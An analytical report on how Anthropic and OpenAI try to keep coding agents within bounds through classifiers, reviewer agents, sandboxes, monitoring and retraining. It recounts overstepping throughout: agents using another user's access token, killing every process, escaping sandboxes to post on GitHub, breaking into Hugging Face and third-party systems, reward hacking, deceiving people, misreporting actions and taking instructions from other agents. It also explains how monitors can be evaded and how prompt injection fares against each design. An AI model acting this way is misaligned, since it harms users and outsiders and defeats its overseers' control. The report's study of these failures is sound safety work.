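When Anthropic changed the default, it began relying on a model's judgement instead of the user's vigilance for most actions. It uses a classifier as well as the agent's own judgement, and the classifier doesn't read the agent's explanations, so Anthropic doesn't rely on the agent's own claim that an action is authorized.

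The classifier and the agent are both Claude models. At launch the classifier ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, and a user could also choose Sonnet 4.6 as the agent. When a user did, the same weights both proposed an action and judged it. The two roles differed in their instructions, the material the model saw and the job it had to do. Trębacz and colleagues explain why the job matters in Codex, which has a similar division. The main agent works to complete the user's task, which creates pressure to treat an approval boundary as one more obstacle. The reviewer only has to decide whether a single action should run.

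A developer that separates the roles this way seems to think that its model can judge well but judges its own plans poorly while carrying them out. But the arrangement is weaker than review by a colleague, because two copies of one model are likely to miss the same problems.

Code alone could not replace the classifier. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) studies the security rules that programmers write in their instruction files for Claude Code. It estimates that the product's built-in controls can cover 16.6% of these rules, and its human check suggests that the true share is much lower. For example, no permission pattern can check the rule "Never commit secrets", because the rule depends on what a file contains, not where it is.

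The classifier works from written instructions, including more than twenty default rules on what to block. Auto mode thus relies on a model following a prompt, as did the sentence about production data that the shop's developer added. Auto mode is stronger than that sentence because the model that reads the rules has no other task to finish, and program code enforces its decision.

Anthropic's trust seems sincere, since auto mode is the default for Claude Code inside the company, where mistakes can be expensive. In one internal session, Claude tried to end processes across about two thousand pods (units in which a computing cluster runs programs) and queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs running on hundreds of processors. The classifier stopped it. Anthropic rightly presents this as a success for auto mode, but it also shows that the acting model could still attempt such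 a thing and that Anthropic had good reason to want a second judgement.

Anthropic still recommends that users review Claude's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to production systems, even though people in one study missed six out of seven dangerous commands. The advice makes sense if someone who reviews five important actions a week is much better at catching problems than someone who sees fifty routine prompts in a morning. Testers did catch fewer dangerous commands as a session went on, which suggests this is so, but even fresh testers stopped only about 17%.

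### Do modes shift the blame to users?

A company that offers a choice of modes can cite that choice in its defense after a mishap. If the shop's agent deletes customers' records in a fast mode, the company can reply that a more cautious one was available. Lemkin got a similar reply before Replit had a planning mode, when The Stack suggested that he should have read the manual instead of believing the agent. Anthropic's documentation warns that auto mode "does not guarantee safety" and does not replace review of sensitive operations. Such warnings are accurate and useful, and they would also help Anthropic in a dispute with a customer.

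Developers can answer that users differ in the risk they accept, and that only the user knows how much harm a mistake would do. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a set of customer accounts that Anthropic published as marketing, gives examples. Kai Zhou, an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro, uses auto mode for all his coding but personally checks Claude's reviews of other people's work. Chad Kunsman, at the software company Gusto, leaves auto mode when a session touches production systems and verifies each call by hand. Evan Magnussen, at Garner Health, does not let the classifier approve messages to other people. A single fixed level of caution would be too strict for some of each user's work and too lax for the rest.

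"Ultimately, you're still responsible for what happens," Kunsman says. That is reasonable for an engineer who knows the options and can picture the damage, but much less so for a beginner who builds an app by describing it and has never heard of a production database. That user doesn't know the product has any mode other than the one it starts in.

The charge is strongest against approval prompts. Each click records that the user agreed, but after Anthropic's study a developer can hardly treat that record as proof that the user understood. Auto mode moves some of the responsibility back to the developer, because the user never sees the actions that the classifier allows and so can't be faulted for approving them. The user can still be faulted for the choice of mode, but since August Anthropic has made that choice for everyone on the affected plans who has not made it themselves.

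Sessions still start with manual approval by default in organizations that have applied Anthropic's configuration for HIPAA, the American health privacy law. This exception looks more like caution about legal duties than a judgement about the classifier, since Anthropic's tests give no reason to think that people are better reviewers in a hospital.

### Codex's Auto-review

OpenAI released a similar feature for Codex in April 2026, a month after auto mode. OpenAI's *Auto-review* calls it "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant". The agent works in the same sandbox, with the same limits on files and networks, but a second agent, instead of the user, reviews its requests to go beyond those limits.

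Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the effect with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use. Of these, 9,280 ran inside the sandbox without review. The reviewer approved 713 of the remaining 720 and refused seven. After four of the refusals the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped to ask the user. Manual approval would have interrupted the user 720 times instead of three.

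OpenAI's reviewer receives more information than Anthropic's classifier, including the results of tool calls and the messages the agent showed the user, though not the agent's hidden reasoning. In the shop, this could include the query that returned real customers' orders. But the agent's account of what it is doing could also influence the reviewer's decision, a risk Anthropic chose to avoid. Neither company has published a test of both designs on the same overeager actions. OpenAI's reviewer caught 90.3% of artificial overeager cases, but Anthropic's 17% miss rate comes from real ones, so we can't tell from these figures which design is better.

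When an action is refused, the agent receives much the same message in both products. Codex tells it not to pursue the same outcome by other means, and to continue only with a materially safer alternative or ask the user. The harness interrupts the agent after three consecutive refusals, or ten among the last 50 reviews.

Anthropic commissioned a comparison on prompt injection from the testing firm Trajectory Labs. Three Claude models in auto mode each faced 720 attempts, none of which succeeded, while 5.83% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review. Most of this difference came from the models performing the tasks rather than from the two modes. With permission checks bypassed, attacks succeeded against the latest Claude models only 0.09% of the time on average, so auto mode had almost no attacks left to stop. The rate for GPT-5.6 Sol with full access was 19.03%, so Auto-review removed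 more than two thirds of the successful attacks. OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review after the test.

The larger difference is how much each design relies on the second model. In Codex the sandbox limits what unreviewed actions can reach, and the reviewer handles the few that need to go further. In Claude Code the sandbox is a separate feature that users can combine with auto mode, and without it more depends on the classifier's judgement. OpenAI therefore seems to rely somewhat less on any model. Trębacz and colleagues call Auto-review a compromise, though, and hope for agents that companies can trust with the same permissions as employees, perhaps as soon as late 2026. Such agents would need sound judgement of their own, which a developer can only put into the weights.

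## What does a developer assume when it retrains the model?

If the company that makes the shop's agent also trains the model behind it, it can retrain the model to check which database it has reached before deleting anything. Unlike a permission rule, which protects only the systems it covers, this change applies wherever anyone uses the model. But the company has to assume that the model will follow the norm in situations that its training didn't include.

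### From a mishap to a training task

Developers often use reinforcement learning to teach a model norms. The model attempts a task many times, a grader scores each attempt, and the training program adjusts the weights so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. To teach a norm this way, a developer needs tasks in which the model could break the norm and a grader that detects when it does.

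The developer starts by collecting failures. Before releasing Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, Anthropic let its staff use early versions and gathered hundreds of observations. An older model checked about a tenth of the new model's actions in Claude Code, and another reviewed several hundred thousand records from the training.

Engineers then turn the failures into tasks. Anthropic describes one method in its assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into outsiders' systems during security tests. Engineers make an ordinary training task impossible by adding a legitimate obstacle, such as a file the model has no permission to open. The model earns a reward only if it accepts failure without trying to get around the obstacle. Engineers also look for existing tasks that accidentally reward bad behaviour, and repair or remove them.

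To retrain the shop's agent, the company could write several hundred cleanup tasks with differently named databases, some for testing and some holding customers' records. The grader would reward the agent for checking which kind of database it had reached and for asking when the request was unclear. Some tasks should require a deletion, or the model might learn never to delete anything.

Finally, the developer tests the model on new cases, such as a mailbox or a storage volume if all the training tasks involved databases. An agent that is careful in these cases has probably learned to check before it destroys anything, while a careless one has only learned something about databases.

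Anthropic says that, except for a review of the training records, its alignment tests of Claude Mythos Preview shared no tools, prompts or detailed scenarios with the training. Some of the tests for reckless actions continued real sessions in which Opus 4.6 or an early Mythos Preview had misbehaved. Anthropic admits that these tests could make a new model look better than it is if it misbehaves just as badly in other situations.

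### Overeager actions in the Claude system cards

Anthropic's system cards record how overeager actions changed from one model to the next. Anthropic's staff saw Opus 4.6 take several. When it was asked to make a pull request but wasn't logged in to GitHub, it searched an internal system, found an access token that it knew belonged to another user, and used it. In another case, it used an internal tool in an unsupported way by turning on a setting whose name included a warning that misuse would get people fired. Another time, it thought a process it had started was broken, so it shut down every process its user was running on that system.

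The agent that deleted PocketOS's data in April also ran on Opus 4.6 and looked for a token after hitting an obstacle. Anthropic had documented this tendency more than two months earlier and had judged that none of the problems it found were serious enough to affect the release.

Opus 4.6 also overstepped when given impossible tasks on a graphical interface, where an agent works by looking at a screen and clicking. When a task involved a repository that did not exist, the model created the repository and then an issue to tag in it. It often ran code to get around broken web pages, despite instructions to use only the graphical interface. In programming work, unlike on the graphical interface, prompts reduced the overstepping somewhat, and Anthropic changed Claude Code accordingly.

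Yet Opus 4.6 was less likely than earlier models to take directly destructive actions. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a page of unofficial notes on the Mythos Preview card, reports failure rates from a test of destructive actions in production systems: 25.0% for Claude Opus 4.5, 8.2% for Opus 4.6 and 0.8% for Mythos Preview. These figures are second-hand, although *Claude Opus 4.6*, another page of the same notes, repeats the last two. If they are right, they suggest that a model can learn to avoid destructive actions without learning to ask first, since Opus 4.6 acted without permission more often than its predecessor in other ways.

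Anthropic partly credits targeted training for Mythos Preview's improvement. Early versions caused a few dozen significant incidents inside the company. In one, a researcher asked the model to end a single evaluation, and it ended all similar evaluations that anyone was running, despite specific warnings to be careful. Anthropic says it adjusted the training several times "with these behaviors in mind" and that all the severe incidents came before some of its most effective changes.

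However, those early versions were already less prone to unwanted actions than Opus 4.6, so part of the fall from 8.2% to 0.8% may have come from greater capability or from training with other aims. The rates compare two finished models, so they don't isolate the effect of the targeted training.

The Mythos Preview card also gives a reason for choosing training over another written rule. Anthropic examined the model's internal activity during overeager and deceptive actions and regularly found signs that the model represented the action as a violation while taking it. If that interpretation is correct, the model often already represented the norm it was breaking. Restating the norm in the prompt might then add little, whereas training could change how much the norm influences the model's actions.

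### Results for later models

Anthropic's summaries for the next models suggested that the improvement had mostly lasted. Anthropic described Claude Opus 4.8 as similar to Mythos Preview on most alignment measures. It placed Claude Mythos 5 slightly behind Mythos Preview and roughly level with Opus 4.8, though it acknowledged that Mythos 5 still sometimes took reckless or destructive actions for a user's sake.

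After the security incidents, Anthropic compared eight models in two new simulated tests. The first was a hacking exercise in which the model had to find a hidden piece of data but could do so only by going outside the permitted systems. Anthropic counted the runs with at least one severely harmful action, such as breaking into a third party's system or deceiving a person. The second test used programming tasks that the model could not finish without probing its sandbox or breaking out of it.

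| Model | Severely harmful action in the hacking exercise | Attempt to leave the sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

These rates can't be compared with the 0.8%, because an automated tester was trying to provoke bad behaviour and the tasks had no honest solution. Anthropic also found that the models took severely harmful actions in the hacking exercise only after correctly concluding that something about the situation was fake. Still, the differences between models are large. Mythos 5 did far worse than Opus 4.8 in the hacking exercise, although the two were rated about equal in the summaries before its release. Anthropic says its pre-release tests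 had not shown misalignment this severe.

A norm that one model follows by disposition can weaken in a later model, so the developer has to test for it again in every new model. A permission rule, by contrast, keeps working when the company replaces the model, as long as the tools stay the same.

The sandbox results improved a good deal after Mythos 5. Anthropic has not confirmed the cause of the differences, but it suspects that reward hacking is mainly responsible and that removing exploitable training tasks helped the newer models. The results were less steady in the hacking exercise, where Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did much better than Mythos 5 but caused severe harm more often than Opus 4.6.

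### The training tasks left out of Mythos 5

The best evidence that training causes such changes comes from a decision that Anthropic now regrets. When it trained Mythos 5, it had early versions of a few tasks that rewarded the model for accepting an obstacle. Its staff doubted the tasks' quality, and weak evidence suggested that the tasks made the model lazy, so Anthropic trained one version of Mythos 5 with them and one without. The version without them also had a new penalty for asking unnecessary questions.

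The version without the tasks did slightly worse in the alignment tests, but the difference was within the normal variation between training runs. Employees found this version much more usable, so Anthropic released it. After further experiments, Anthropic is "reasonably confident" that leaving out the tasks was a mistake. It now thinks the tasks were not particularly responsible for the laziness and that removing them probably contributed to Mythos 5's unusual misalignment.

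In a follow-up comparison, Anthropic measured biased reasoning, meaning interpreting evidence in whatever way justifies continuing the task. During one of the incidents, for example, Mythos 5 kept insisting that the real internet was a simulation. A grading model scored each simulated run from 1 to 10, where 1 is best.

| Version | Average score for biased reasoning |
|---|---|
| Midway through training | about 5.2 |
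| The same model after further training with more of these alignment tasks | about 2.8 |
| The same model after further training as the released Mythos 5 | about 4.1 |

Both versions started from the same weights, so this comparison is much better evidence of a cause than the difference between two system cards. But the released model's training may have differed in other ways, such as the penalty for questions, and the test used only 12 scenarios. The test also measured the model's reasoning, which is related to unauthorized deletion but distinct from it.

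Graders can teach a model more than their designers intend. A penalty for unnecessary questions spares users some pointless ones, but it may also discourage questions like the one the shop's agent needed to ask before it deleted the customers' records, because a grader may not be able to tell the difference.

### Does the norm reach new situations?

Anthropic reported a gap of this kind in the Opus 4.6 card. In a small pilot study, an automated tester gave the model a simulated desktop with ordinary office programs and tried to get it to misbehave. Anthropic found misuse that was absent or much rarer in text conversations. In one case the model put instructions for making mustard gas into a spreadsheet, and in another it helped with the accounts of a group strongly implied to be a violent gang. Anthropic concluded that its standard alignment training was "likely less effective" on graphical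 interfaces. Opus 4.5 gave similar results, so the gap was not new.

This finding concerns harmful requests from users, while the deleted database involved an honest user and an agent that went too far. But Opus 4.6's overeager actions were also harder to suppress on a graphical interface than in programming work. In the shop's case, an agent trained at the command line might check every deletion there but still click "delete all" on an administration page. Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview brought major improvements against misuse on graphical interfaces and took fewer overeager actions there, so training may be able to close much of the gap.

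Other evidence suggests that training can improve behaviour that the developer wasn't targeting. Opus 5's average score for biased reasoning fell from about 4.4 early in reinforcement learning to about 1.7 near the end. Anthropic was not tracking it closely at the time, and attributes the decline to training changes made for other reasons.

Bad behaviour can spread in the same way. Anthropic trained a variant of Opus 4.8 on tasks that encouraged reward hacking, then placed it in a simplified simulation of the July attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The variant carried out the attack in 38% of runs, while none of the eight models in the table ever did. A developer that leaves flawed graders in its programming tasks may therefore cause misconduct in situations that have little to do with programming.

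Anthropic thinks that training in simulations may incline its models to assume they are in a simulation whenever they are unsure, and during the incidents this assumption was wrong. In about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training episodes, the model justified reckless, dishonest or destructive actions by observing that a website or application was not real. In one of these episodes, it correctly recognized that it was in a sandbox and used this to justify buying a ticket with a colleague's payment card.

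The shop's developer can't easily avoid this problem, because it won't let a half-trained model practise on real customers' records. The training records will be invented, and the model may notice. It could then learn to treat all such data carefully, or learn that care matters only when the data looks real. Both lessons could earn the same score in training.

### Ten failures and an automated researcher

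Designing this kind of training takes skilled people a long time, which is one reason a developer may prefer a quick rule. In August 2026, Anthropic published a study of whether Claude could do the work instead. It asked Claude to act as an automated researcher and correct ten alignment failures, including deception and sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user), by training other models further. Claude improved its training methods through repeated testing, and the methods had to raise scores on safety benchmarks without reducing the models' general abilities.

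Anthropic reports that Claude found a fix for all ten failures. The best methods also worked on benchmarks that Anthropic had withheld from the research and on Petri, an open-source tool that tests a model in long simulated conversations. They also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger than those Claude had worked on.

For deception, Claude's method closed 85% of the gap between the model's original score and a perfect one, while human researchers' methods closed 20%. If a model originally behaved honestly in 60 of 100 test cases, closing 85% of the gap would raise this to 94, and closing 20% would raise it to 68.

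The withheld benchmarks make these results more convincing, because a method that only taught the model to pass one test would probably fail another. The comparison with people is harder to interpret, because the study describes the human methods as ideas from experienced researchers, and Claude may have had more chances to test and revise its own. A benchmark for deception is also much simpler and more controlled than a ten-hour session in which an agent finds somebody else's password. Mythos Preview's worst actions appeared only after its developer's staff began using it, partly because it is hard to reproduce long sessions on connected computers in automated tests.

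In *A3*, Zhang, Sleight and Benton (2026) also reported progress with this approach. Their agent reduced sycophancy, political bias and one type of jailbreak (a prompt that gets a model to ignore its rules) with little human help. If such tools work on large commercial models, retraining could become quick and cheap enough to be a practical alternative to a new permission rule. If a developer still added only the rule, that would be stronger evidence of what it believes, because time and cost could no longer explain the choice.

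### A model that OpenAI did not release

A developer that finds a bad disposition before release can withhold the model. OpenAI confirmed on 28 September 2026 that it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that, in OpenAI's tests, the model tended to go beyond its authorized tasks without checking back. It also did not always report its actions accurately. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* adds that the model relied on external tools when this was unsafe.

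Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorization and communicating with users. It had improved on laziness, the tendency to give up when a task becomes difficult. Reporter.gr's *Η OpenAI ακυρώνει την κυκλοφορία νέου μοντέλου τεχνητής νοημοσύνης* quotes Jain on the need for a balance in which a model stays within its limits but does not give up when it meets an obstacle.

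Anthropic had faced the same choice with Mythos 5 and released the version that its staff found more usable. OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra, its more persistent model. Anthropic's tests had shown only a small regression, while OpenAI's showed that GPT-6.1 Astra was worse than its predecessor in two important respects. OpenAI also decided after a summer of public incidents, and its customers still had a current model because GPT-6 Astra was already on sale.

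OpenAI changed no weights when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra or when it rolled back the flattering GPT-4o in 2025, but in both cases it treated the fault as lying in the model. The evidence for this is fairly strong in Astra's case, because OpenAI had planned to use the model in Codex, where a sandbox and a reviewing agent already limited what it could do. OpenAI apparently did not think these limits made up for a model that exceeded its authorization. They would also have done little about false reports to users.

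OpenAI's plans for the model are less clear. Mediafax's *OpenAI abandonează GPT-6.1 Astra înainte de lansare*, which cites Reuters, says the company gave no new release date. Reporter.gr writes that OpenAI will concentrate on the safety of future, more capable models, while Mint leaves open a later release of this one. Further training of GPT-6.1 Astra would suggest that OpenAI thinks it can correct the model's fault. A move to a new model would be harder to interpret, because OpenAI might think the fault can't be corrected or just isn't worth the effort.

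### Does retraining show trust?

A developer that retrains its model must trust its training methods to some extent, or the work would be pointless. This doesn't mean it trusts the model to keep the norm, since it retrains because the present model has behaved badly. Whether it trusts the new model depends on the test results, which it may not know when it chooses the remedy.

A developer may also retrain because no access rule can express the norm. When Opus 4.6 shut down all its user's processes, it presumably had permission to stop every one of them, not only the one it was worried about. Even a developer with a very low opinion of its model might train it to behave better in such cases.

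This explanation does not cover everything that Anthropic did. Early versions of Mythos Preview searched the memory of running programs for passwords and tokens. Code can block much of that, but Anthropic still trained the model against it. It said that Claude "should behave appropriately when other layers fail", which does not imply that the other layers are unnecessary or that the model is reliable. Mythos Preview also occasionally put confidential information on web pages that outsiders could reach, and Anthropic responded by adding a classifier and restricting network traffic.

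A company that rents its model, as Replit does, can't retrain it, so the lack of a training fix doesn't show what the company thinks of the model. The closest it can come to retraining is to report the failure to the model's developer or switch to another model. Switching would be some evidence of distrust, but price and speed also influence that decision.

Even when a company owns its model, retraining is often weak evidence of what the company believes. Anthropic and OpenAI train new models every few months and would include some work on overeager actions whatever their views. The freedom a company gives the retrained model is more informative. Anthropic says its staff gave Mythos Preview more access and checked on it less often than they had earlier models because it seemed so reliable, which shows that they trusted it in practice. Yet the company urged outside customers not to use the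 model where a reckless action could cause harm that is hard to reverse, and it did not expect auto mode to remove the risk entirely.

Anthropic compares the model to an experienced mountain guide, who is more careful than a novice but takes clients to more dangerous places. If the rate of destructive actions falls from 8.2% to 0.8%, as in the second-hand figures, and people then give the agent ten times as many risky tasks, the number of destructive actions stays about the same. The agent may also have wider access by then, so each action could do more damage.

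## What did OpenAI and Anthropic, which control every layer, change after the incidents of 2026?

Replit could not retrain the model that deleted Lemkin's data, and Cursor could not retrain the one that deleted PocketOS's. OpenAI and Anthropic can change the weights, the prompts, the harness and the machines their agents run on. When either company fixes one layer and leaves another alone, the reason can't be that someone else owns the model, though it could still be speed, cost or legal exposure.

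OpenAI documented its repairs more fully than Anthropic did, in about ten posts between July and December 2026. Most concern research models, which OpenAI trains and tests internally. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* cautions that such models may not have finished their safety training. A restriction on a research model is therefore weak evidence of how far OpenAI trusts the models it sells.

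### A long-running model

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes an internal model built to work alone for very long periods. Employees used it under monitoring and saw failures that OpenAI's earlier tests had missed. In one case the model was competing in a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had instructed it to report its results only on the company's Slack, but the contest required submissions on GitHub. Earlier models had given up at this point, but this one got out of its sandbox and submitted its results on GitHub.

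The two sets of instructions conflicted, which is some excuse. But the restriction to Slack was explicit, and the sandbox should have been a second hint. OpenAI closed the submission quickly, but other contestants had already seen the method and later used it.

OpenAI paused access to the model and made four changes before restoring it to a limited group:

- It turned the observed failures into new tests.
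- It trained the model further, in part to remember its instructions over long sessions.
- It added a monitor that follows the whole session and can pause it, because a series of harmless-looking steps can lead to a result that nobody would have approved.
- It gave users a better view of the model's actions and more control over them.

OpenAI changed the model's dispositions before putting it back into use. It could wait because it could keep the model switched off until the training was done, which a company with paying customers usually can't do.

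The training in memory also implies that the model forgot the rule rather than defied it. If a model forgets a rule after ten hours, better memory may be all it needs. But forgetting can't be the whole explanation, because in another session the model met a block and said openly, to the user and in its reasoning, that it was working around the block.

OpenAI replayed a small set of the bad sessions with the new safeguards, which caught considerably more than before. OpenAI judged the misses to be of low severity. One was a command that would have ended every process the model had permission to end on that machine if it had not timed out. It did no harm, but only by luck, and the conduct was much the same as when Claude Opus 4.6 shut down all its user's processes. OpenAI published no counts from the replay, so it is hard to tell how large the improvement was.

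### The first repair failed within days

On the day OpenAI published that post, it also established that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (26 August 2026), agents in training had been exchanging messages and reaching the internet without authorization since May, and one internal team noticed some of this late that month. On 5 July, after the agents' activity caused an outage in an internal service, the security team opened an incident. It closed the weakness it knew about, removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the service, and the security tests resumed. By 8 July the agents were communicating and reaching the internet again, and a few days later they were inside Hugging Face's systems.

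OpenAI's repair on 5 July was quick and did not change the model, but it is not evidence of how much OpenAI trusted it. The people who led the response did not know how much the agents had been communicating or what the messages meant. They believed they had a damaged service with a security hole, so they repaired the service. If the team that saw the messages in May had been in charge, it might have paused training on the same evidence.

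OpenAI reacted much more broadly once it understood what had happened. It stopped the tests, locked away the weights of the research model that had done most of the damage, and delayed its largest training runs. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release.

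Agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol were involved as well as that research model, and they copied some private test data from Hugging Face into a public dataset. These agents had fewer safeguards than customers get, but they ran on a model that OpenAI also offers in Codex.

### Causes and fixes

OpenAI's August account lists four kinds of misbehaviour and several failures in the protections around the models. The table pairs each cause with the fix that best matches it. Two of the fixes, monitoring and a change in staff procedures, don't belong to any of the five layers. In monitoring, other models read an agent's reasoning and actions and alert people. Unlike an action classifier, which judges a step before it happens, a monitor usually reacts afterwards.

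| Cause | Layer fixed | Fix | Reported | Status when reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents cheated to get a high score | Model | Graders that assess how the agent did the task, as well as the result | 18 and 26 August | Expanding |
| Agents kept working on tasks that seemed impossible | Model | Rewards for asking or for stopping safely | 26 August | Expanding |
| Agents adopted goals from one another | Model | Training to distrust unauthorized instructions | 26 August | Being built |
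| Agents communicated without authorization | Sandbox | Contact only between authorized agents | 23 October | In place |
| The sandbox had unknown weaknesses | Sandbox | Stronger isolation and more barriers to the internet | 18 and 26 August | Partly in place |
| Monitors did not cover these tests | Monitoring | Required for all training and tests with tools, for models as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol or more so | 18 August | In force |
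| The tests lacked the safeguards that customers' products have | None named | None announced as such | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| Staff were slow to pass on early warnings | Staff procedures | Automatic alerts, and clearer rules on who can stop a run | 26 August | Alerts in place, rules in progress |

The evidence for the second cause is unusually clear. The agents were taking a test of 898 hacking tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 tasks, 22% of the total, made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another during the incident. Many agents had already obtained the required answer by cheating, but they had read about the test online and concluded that the grader would also check their method. They kept attacking Hugging Face for days, which could not raise their scores because OpenAI's version of the grader did not check the method.

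OpenAI is more cautious about how the models acquired these habits. Its reviewers found that attempts to probe the surrounding systems became more common during a training run that contributed to the research model, and that the training then reinforced those attempts. OpenAI says this "may have contributed" to the habits. The admission is credible because it reflects badly on OpenAI's own training, but it rests on a review after the event, not on a comparison with a model trained differently.

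### Did the model come last?

According to the table, OpenAI had monitoring and some barriers in place by late August but was still expanding its training against cheating and persistence. This could give the impression that OpenAI diagnosed a fault in the model and then mostly fixed other things.

The gap in time was smaller than that, and only monitoring was clearly ahead of training. OpenAI had built new barriers around its network by 26 August, but it was still rolling out the more isolated sandboxes. It had also been training models against such behaviour before the incident. On 18 August it said it was already applying its main alignment techniques at more stages of training, and on 26 August it said its next models already incorporated many of the advances.

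It is also easier to tell when a monitor is in place than when a disposition is, because a company can make monitoring compulsory on a particular day. OpenAI evidently kept examining the causes in the table after it put the barriers in place. In December, its *How we measure alignment* described tests for a later model, GPT-6.2, that correspond closely to those causes. The tests check whether agents get past explicit refusals, attack systems outside their task or carry out unauthorized requests from other agents.

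Good scores on such tests would still need careful interpretation. To its surprise, OpenAI found that models that think a lot about how a test works respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Models that did better in the tests also tended to do better in real use, so the scores are useful for comparing models but less useful for predicting how often a customer will have trouble.

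The order of the fixes therefore reveals little about trust, since a company can add restrictions faster than it can train a model, whatever it believes. OpenAI's sacrifices are better evidence that it took the danger seriously, because a company that wanted only to look careful could have given up less. OpenAI estimates that monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing power as the monitored models use, and it accepted delays to its most important research.

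### A hundredfold difference

The seventh row of the table has no fix, which is odd given the results of a test OpenAI built after the incident. The test measures how often a model compromises the surrounding infrastructure while working on the same kind of hacking task. OpenAI reports that the rate can fall more than a hundredfold when the model runs with ChatGPT's normal harness and system prompt.

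This effect is much larger than the one Anthropic measured when it added a written rule against reward hacking, and applying an existing prompt and harness takes almost no effort. Yet OpenAI does not list them among its remedies for internal tests. This is most likely because it runs these tests to find out what a model can do with few restraints, and a prompt that makes the model cautious would distort the results. OpenAI therefore wants the model to behave worse in the test than it would in the product, and has to rely on the sandbox to contain it.

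The figure has two weaknesses. The word "can" suggests a best case, and OpenAI changed the prompt and the harness together. If most of the effect came from the prompt, the model is very obedient once somebody tells it the limits. If it came from the harness, perhaps because the harness left out tools that the attack needed, the result has little to do with obedience. Repeating the test with only one of the two changes would show which explanation is right. The answer would matter a good deal to a company like the shop's, which takes the model from OpenAI but writes its own harness.

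### After 20 September

On 20 September, a research model in training reached the internet from an environment that was supposed to have no access. OpenAI attributed this to a configuration error. The barriers it had reported in August were therefore not enough to prevent this.

OpenAI's monitoring worked better in September than in July. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the system flagged the September breach within 15 minutes and that a person began to review the alert three minutes later. In July, the agents had regained internet access by the 8th, but the investigation that uncovered them began only after an alert on the 19th. OpenAI also replayed the July activity with its new system, which raised an alert about half an hour after the agents left their sandbox and more than 30 hours before they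 entered Hugging Face. The replay is weaker evidence than the September detection because OpenAI knew beforehand exactly what the system had to find.

OpenAI stopped training its most capable models for 11 days and changed the training setup before restarting on 1 October. ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026) reproduces a statement in which OpenAI says it has removed live internet access for all frontier models during training. The models instead learn to browse and search in what OpenAI calls an offline world, a stored copy of part of the web.

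Before the restart, OpenAI had teams of its strongest models look for ways out. It had kept connections to a few services after July, for purposes such as logging, and the teams found weaknesses in almost all of them, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. OpenAI says it repaired what they found. It also says there was no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from the monitors, as quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. That claim does not rule out routes that are harder to exploit, and the agents at Hugging Face had shown that they would put in effort.

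A lasting fix is better evidence of where a developer places its rules than an initial one, and OpenAI's ban on internet access during frontier model training looks lasting. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* reports that the ban will stay until better safeguards "justify broader internet access", but gives no criteria for those safeguards. OpenAI attributes the ban to the current state of alignment research, monitoring and internet security. Citing alignment research comes close to openly admitting that it doesn't trust its models during training.

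However, OpenAI also says that training and most testing don't need the live internet. If so, the ban limits OpenAI less than it appears to, and a company that trusted its models much more might have adopted it too. The offline world must have taken a lot of work to build, but OpenAI has to do most of that work only once.

Outsiders have confirmed only a little of this. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), which carries a Reuters report, says that METR and Redwood Research, two organizations that study AI risks, found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review. OpenAI told them it had since patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the patches. The "status" entries in the table also rest on OpenAI's word.

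That may change, because in November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside evaluators, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. One of them, METR, will examine both alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. OpenAI linked the agreements to a commitment it had made at the White House. They came in the same week as a lawsuit in which California alleged 80 incidents showing a "loss of control", so OpenAI has a strong legal reason to prefer fixes it can demonstrate.

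### Different layers at different stages

OpenAI has also described in general terms which layers it relies on. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from 28 September, argues that developers should have to write a structured safety document before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* summarizes the proposed contents as alignment training, containment and monitoring. OpenAI calls alignment training, and in particular removing rewards for cheating, the first line of defence.

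One of the guidelines shows that the layers can interfere with each other. OpenAI advises developers not to let automatic graders see a model's step-by-step reasoning. If a grader penalized every thought about cheating, the model might learn to leave out such thoughts while still cheating, and monitors that read its reasoning would miss the cheating. So a developer that wants to keep this monitoring has to give up penalizing bad reasoning, one of the more obvious ways to train the model.

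OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, covers the whole life of a model and lists four kinds of protection: alignment, sandboxing, safeguards that block actions, and monitoring. During research, OpenAI depends mainly on sandboxing and monitoring because it "cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm". Alignment and the controls built into the product become more important when employees, and then customers, start to use the model. The model has to pass a safety review before each of these steps.

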